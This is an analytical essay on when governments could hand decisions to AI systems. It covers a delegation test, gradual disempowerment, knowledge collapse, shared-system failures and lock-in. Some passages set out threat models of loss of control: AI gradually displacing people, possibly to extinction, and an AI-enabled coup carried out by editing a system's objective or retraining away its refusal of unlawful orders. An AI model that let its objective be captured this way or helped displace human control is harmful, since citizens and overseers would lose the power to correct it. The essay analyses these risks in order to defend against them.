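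A few decisions may be too dangerous to delegate. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is not a treaty, and neither country can easily check what the other does. The statement also doesn't exclude AI from the systems that detect an attack or suggest a response. A president with six minutes to judge an AI system's warning could legally reject its advice but might lack the time or information to do so wisely.

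### Using AI to help people decide

Governments can also use AI in ways that leave the decision with people from the start. In 2024 researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, presented the Habermas Machine, which helps small groups find common ground on divisive questions. Each person writes down an opinion, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines those rankings, as in an election, to select one. The members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

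In experiments with thousands of people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided after the discussion. This is a modest advantage, and the mediators were not necessarily experts. But a mistake does little harm, because if the machine leaves out a minority's objection, someone can point this out and the group can reject the statement. A system that set policy directly would put the omission into effect.

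Researchers have since studied how people could have a say in building AI systems as well as in using them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and identifies points in a system's development where the public could take part, such as choosing the data and setting the objective. The earliest is deciding whether to use AI for the task at all. For example, a citizens' assembly could debate several values of *w* before engineers trained a carbon-price system. Bachmann and colleagues don't test any such procedure, and they recognise that most people would need experts or organisations to represent them on technical matters.

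### A test for delegation

These findings suggest four conditions that a decision should meet before a government lets an AI system settle it.

The main political parties should be able to accept the same written objective, including how much weight it gives to each aim, and not just agree that heating should be "affordable".

The results of delegated decisions should be measurable, so that people independent of the agency and the supplier can tell within a fixed period whether the decisions were good. They also need to look for harm that the measure doesn't capture, as happened with Robodebt's savings target.

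The government should be able to reverse a decision's effects and return people roughly to where they were, at a cost it has estimated in advance. It also needs staff who can still do the job without the AI system, because it may lose that ability even if each decision is reversible.

Someone who loses out from a decision should be able to appeal to a person with the time, information, competence and authority to change it.

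A decision should meet all four conditions, because each guards against a different failure. For example, measuring results doesn't help if people disagree about which results they want. The table applies them to four decisions.

| Decision | Agreed goal | Measurable result | Reversible effect | Working appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving blood between hospitals | Yes | Yes, within days | Usually, if hospitals keep a reserve | Yes, a hospital can call the blood service |
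| Renewing trade licences | Yes | Yes | Yes for renewals, less so for refusals | Yes, if a person decides refusals |
| Recovering welfare debts | Only if it covers fairness as well as savings | Only if someone checks that the debts are real | Often not for families in hardship | Only if the agency has to prove the debt |
| Setting a national carbon price | No | Slowly, and with no comparison group | Partly | No individual appeal, only a vote in parliament |

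Governments can promise an appeal more easily than they can make it work. Green notes that a right to human review relies on people to complain after they have been harmed, and many don't know how. In Los Angeles, only 6% of people sued over debts respond. Suppose an AI system refuses 10,000 benefit claims, 200 people appeal and 80 of them win. The agency might report only 80 mistakes. But if the other 9,800 refusals were wrong just as often, another 3,920 people would have lost money they were entitled to. The true number is probably lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The agency can estimate it by having officials decide a random sample of those 9,800 claims again, without seeing what the system decided.

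## What would be lost if people stopped governing, and could it be undone?

A government could apply those four conditions to every decision and still reach a result that nobody chose. It might sensibly let AI manage blood supplies one year, licence renewals the next, and then tax audits and police patrols. After thirty such steps, few officials would know how to run the country without AI, and the state would depend on its citizens for much less than it does now. Reviewing each decision separately would not reveal either change.

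### Why states need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies in this way even if no AI system tried to seize power. It describes people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence what happens.

Governments serve the public partly because of elections. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that states need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law without force. A state that depends on skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil have less reason to, because they can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing anyone else.

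AI could make other countries more like oil states. Suppose a government collects €600 billion a year in taxes on wages. If half the workforce goes on strike for a month, the government loses about €25 billion, so it has to listen to the strikers. Now suppose AI systems do most of the work, AI companies pay most of the tax, and wage taxes bring in €60 billion. The same strike costs the government €2.5 billion, and most offices and factories stay open.

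The state could also come to depend less on people when it uses force. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours, and a government that mistreats its army risks a coup. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints. They might also let a government predict a protest and stop it before it starts.

Competition makes it hard for a country to limit how much it delegates to AI. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. If one keeps people in charge of most decisions and grows by 2% a year, while the other delegates more and grows by 3%, the second economy will be about 28% larger after 25 years. The first country may then delegate more too, even if most of its citizens would rather not. Companies face similar pressure.

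Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in the economy, politics and culture would reinforce each other. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But people would then depend on the state just as it needed them less. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying, and their systems could produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. Tobacco companies used money to influence both laws and attitudes for decades, even though they had to employ people to do it.

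In the milder outcome, people are comfortable but have little say. In the worst, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson disputes several of these steps in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own the companies and could have AI systems invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Davidson expects wealth to become much more concentrated but sees little reason why everyone would lose control.

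One weakness in this reply is that ownership depends on courts and police to enforce it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on shares has nothing to fall back on if the state takes them. Formal authority can also become empty. The British monarch still approves every act of parliament, but has long since stopped deciding what is in them. (Britain's kings did notice they were losing power, though, and one of them fought a civil war over it.)

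Davidson's more important objection is that aligned AI would defend people. An honest and very capable AI adviser would tell a president that current policy was leading to disaster, and the leading states and AI companies are few enough that their heads could agree to change course. But an AI system is always aligned with someone, and one that faithfully serves a tax ministry may help it collect more tax from people who can no longer resist. Davidson and Kulveit et al. both suggest that citizens could have AI representatives of their own. These could tell a pensioner exactly how the government was neglecting her, but the government would still need a reason to listen.

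If AI systems do what their owners want, Davidson thinks a few people are much more likely to end up with extreme power than everybody is to lose it. He guesses that everybody losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess isn't based on data, but his reasoning is persuasive, because the people at the top would have both the means and the motive to protect themselves, though not necessarily anyone else.

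Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. The scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of control but none that slows it, as if people would not organise against losing their influence. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps long before it acts. Such reactions could change or reverse the trend, or cause serious upheaval of their own.

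This view has some historical support. In 2020, British students made their government abandon its grading model within days. But ministers still feared voters, and schools still had teachers' assessments to use instead. Resistance is most likely to work early, when the harm is small and many people do not yet see a reason to resist. Davidson thinks a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, but this is true only if they respond before they lose the means to do so.

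### Officials who can refuse

In an essay in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore defends resistance inside bureaucracies and argues that better algorithms cannot replace it. Designers can make a system less biased or more accurate, but the more smoothly it carries out orders, the more power it gives to whoever issues them.

Needing many officials to carry out a policy can protect against abuse, because any of them might expose it. Suppose the minister who secretly lowers benefits in districts that voted against her needs 100 officials to do it, and each has a 3% chance of refusing and telling a journalist, independently of the others. With these invented figures, there is a 95% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). If software replaces all but five of them, the chance falls to 14%. Real officials influence each other, so 95% is probably too high, as Robodebt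 suggests.

Livermore doesn't think keeping a human in the loop is enough to preserve this protection, because people who sit alone and click "approve" all day have nobody to argue with. He uses "algocracy" more mildly than Danaher does, to mean algorithms that support institutions in which people really argue. He calls a state that has lost this resistance an "algoarchy".

Even a decision that looks technical, such as who gets a public contract, can have political effects. An official who gives a contract to her cousin is corrupt, but one who gives work to firms from a newly arrived community may help bring that community into politics. Local officials can also use contracts to build alliances against the national government. Livermore still thinks Albania's corruption may justify more automation there, although he is discussing the promise that Diella would choose who wins contracts.

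Officials who resist orders can also protect injustice. After the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, many local officials used their discretion to delay integration. Automating their decisions could have helped a government enforce the ruling faster, but it could also have let a government that opposed the ruling ignore it everywhere at once. The effect of automation therefore depends largely on who can change the system's objective.

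Whoever controls an AI system's objective governs through that system. Suppose an AI system divides police patrols between districts according to the risk of violence, and the president's office can edit the definition of "violence". The office could add unlicensed protests to the definition and so send thousands of officers to opposition districts without giving any of them an unusual order. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would go further and use AI in place of the soldiers and officials it would otherwise have to persuade. Davidson considers such a coup more worrying than the gradual path because it would concentrate power even more.

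Designers could build an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, which might make it more dependable than an official who might obey out of fear. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove that safeguard. The law would have to prevent the people who give the orders from retraining it, for example by requiring parliament's approval and a public record for every change to its objective.

### How a country could forget how to govern

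Officials also learn by making decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, models what happens to a society's knowledge when people no longer need to learn.

The model has two kinds of knowledge. To set a hospital's budget, an official needs general knowledge, such as how hospitals respond when money is short, and specific knowledge, such as how many beds this hospital needs next year. When she works out the budget herself, she learns mainly about this hospital, but also a little about hospitals in general, which she can pass on to colleagues. If an AI system gives her the right number of beds, it saves her that work, but she then adds less to the general knowledge that officials share.

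General knowledge also goes out of date as medicine and the population change. Let *X* be the amount of general knowledge, *L* what people add to it in a year by learning, and *D* how fast the world changes. In a simplified notation, the model's rule is

1 / *X* next year = 1 / (*X* + *L*) + *D*

If *D* is 0.1 and knowledge (*X*) and learning (*L*) are both 5, knowledge stays at 5. If AI advice cuts learning to 2.5 and it stays there, knowledge falls to about 4.3 the next year and eventually settles at about 3.9. But learning would not stay at 2.5, because learning about one hospital is less useful to someone who understands hospitals poorly. As general knowledge falls, people put less effort into learning, and knowledge falls further.

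Whether this decline stops depends on how sharply people cut their effort. In the model, effort *e* imposes a burden of *e*^*α* / *α*, and people keep working until the benefit of a little more effort equals the added burden, *e*^(*α* − 1). Suppose AI leaves that benefit half as large once everyone has adjusted. Effort then halves if *α* is 2, but falls to one thirty-second of its earlier level if *α* is 1.2.

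The turning point is at *α* = 1.25. Above it, a society that has lost nearly all its general knowledge will start to rebuild it. Below it, the little knowledge that remains keeps shrinking, and the society can get trapped with almost none. More accurate AI makes it easier to fall into this trap, and beyond a certain accuracy every society with *α* below 1.25 does. With *α* above 1.25, more accurate AI still erodes general knowledge but doesn't wipe it out. AI advice can therefore improve each decision today and still leave people worse off in the long run.

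These results depend on strong assumptions. The model assumes that specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge, and in the main version AI adds no general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some, general knowledge didn't disappear completely, but human learning could still collapse as long as the AI's contribution was an imperfect substitute. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. In a real ministry, experienced officials can teach new ones.

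*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how strongly effort responds to AI, although their whole result depends on it. The closest real-world evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the model, but some of the same discussions may have moved to private chats. Programmers may also have used the time they saved to solve harder problems and share the answers.

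*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a policy summary from the MIT Stone Center, describes the model's remedy as a temporary ban on agentic AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on the AI's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi call this politically infeasible. A health minister would find it especially hard to defend hospital budgets that she had deliberately made worse by restricting AI.

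Governments have a better option, because they employ the people whose knowledge they need to preserve. According to the summary, learning holds up better in professions with mandatory training. A ministry could choose a tenth of its hospital budgets at random each year and have officials prepare them without AI, then compare the results. Those budgets might be slightly worse, but the ministry would keep people who could spot a bad one. But a finance minister looking for savings might cut this programme first, since nothing would visibly go wrong for years.

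### Fifty governments and one system

Countries can currently learn from each other's mistakes. If many of them hand decisions to the same AI system, they may all make the same mistake at once.

Suppose each of fifty governments has a 5% chance of a grave failure in any year, such as a famine or a banking collapse, and these failures are independent. On average, 2.5 governments fail each year. If all fifty then adopt one AI system with a 2% chance of failing gravely in any year, the average falls to one failure a year (50 × 2%). But because they share the system, all fifty governments fail in the same year, on average once every 50 years.

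With separate governments, ten or more would fail in the same year only about once in 6,000 years. With the shared system, all fifty have an 18% chance of failing together within a decade (1 − 0.98¹⁰). That would be far worse than fifty failures spread over fifty years, because a country with a famine could not get grain from its neighbours, send refugees to them, or later copy a policy that had worked elsewhere.

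The comparison overstates the advantage of human governments, because their failures aren't independent either. Banks in many countries failed together in 2008, partly because regulators shared the same mistaken beliefs. Countries could also use several AI systems. Suppose five systems each serve ten countries, and each system has an independent 3% chance of failing in a given year. The average rises from 1 failure a year to 1.5, but the chance that all fifty countries fail in the same year drops from one in 50 to about one in 41 million (0.03⁵).

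That figure is realistic only if the systems really differ. Five companies that train on the same data could easily build systems with the same blind spot. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a theoretical study of a related problem, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues find that people learn less well about at least one thing when a single global system for pooling information replaces specialised local ones. A country that gives up its own system may therefore lose some local accuracy as well as a safeguard against shared mistakes.

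### How a handover becomes permanent

Parliament may be unable to end a delegation even if the law allows it to do so at any time. This is lock-in, a state in which nobody can in practice change a decision or take power back.

The most ordinary way for people to lose the ability to govern is through loss of staff. A finance ministry might have 200 budget analysts and need at least 120 to prepare a budget without AI. If it delegates the budget to AI and stops replacing analysts who leave, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year, it will have 118 by the fifth year, which is too few. If the law schedules the first full review for the tenth year, only about 70 will be left by then, and parliament will have no quick way to train more because the people who could have taught them will have left too.

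Dependence on a supplier can also make it hard to take decisions back from an AI system. If a company owns the system and stores twenty years of tax records in a format only its software can read, it can demand a very high price when the contract ends. A country that takes decisions back while its rivals don't may also lose investment or military strength. People who gain from the arrangement will defend it too. A region that receives more money under the system's budget has a reason to vote against any change, even if it should not have received the extra money.

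Kulveit and colleagues describe the most serious way that delegation could become hard to undo, in which the public can no longer force the state to return control. Voters might elect a party that promises to end the delegation, but the state could ignore them because it would no longer need their taxes, work or consent. A legal right to take back control would then be of little use.

Some precautions would make lock-in less likely. Parliament could make every delegation expire after four years unless a simple majority renews it, so that doing nothing returns the decision to people. The ministry could own its data and keep the ability to move it to another supplier. Staff could also run the service without AI for two weeks each year, with real cases and deadlines, to check that they still can, much as hospitals test their backup generators.

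Such rules protect one service at a time, so someone also has to track how much people have handed over to AI overall. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how complicated laws have become, and how much elections still influence what happens. A country could set a limit in advance, such as not automating its courts, police and army at the same time. But Kulveit and colleagues expect most restrictions on AI to be temporary fixes, because the more of AI's benefits a country gives up, the more pressure it will face to drop the restrictions. Agreements between countries would help, but countries would be tempted to cheat on them, as they are with climate agreements.

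### The cost of refusing

Human rule can also end in disaster. Human governments have started world wars and caused famines, and several have enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people. Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war with people in charge, but it isn't zero. If it were 0.5%, the risk over a century would be 39%. An AI system that settled disputes well enough to halve the yearly risk would cut that to 22%.

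Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that letting them make big decisions might one day look like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old. He also argues that handing over decisions doesn't have to mean losing control, since a patient who lets a good surgeon operate has more control over her health than one who insists on operating on herself.

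The patient can choose another surgeon next time, though, and that option can be very valuable. Suppose a health system run by AI has a good chance of saving 2,000 more lives a year than human officials would, but might instead cause 10,000 more deaths a year. The table shows the expected number of lives saved over 50 years. In the last column, the government notices a bad system and takes back control after two years.

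| Chance that the system is bad | Refuse | Hand over permanently | Hand over reversibly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 40,000 | 88,000 |
| 20% | 0 | −20,000 | 76,000 |

A permanent handover saves more lives than refusing if the risk is 10%, but does more harm than good if the risk is 20%. A reversible handover does best in both cases, so supporters of AI government have as much reason as its critics to pay for spare staff and regular drills. Refusing altogether would be a mistake here, because a reversible handover could save tens of thousands of lives.

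The last column assumes that the government can recognise a bad system within two years and still run hospitals itself. If the government needed ten years, a reversible handover would still save 60,000 to 80,000 lives. If it never recognised the problem, or no longer had anyone who could run the hospitals, the handover would be permanent even if it were legally reversible. The example also limits the harm to 10,000 deaths a year, but a system that controlled an army could do much more harm before anyone could take back control.
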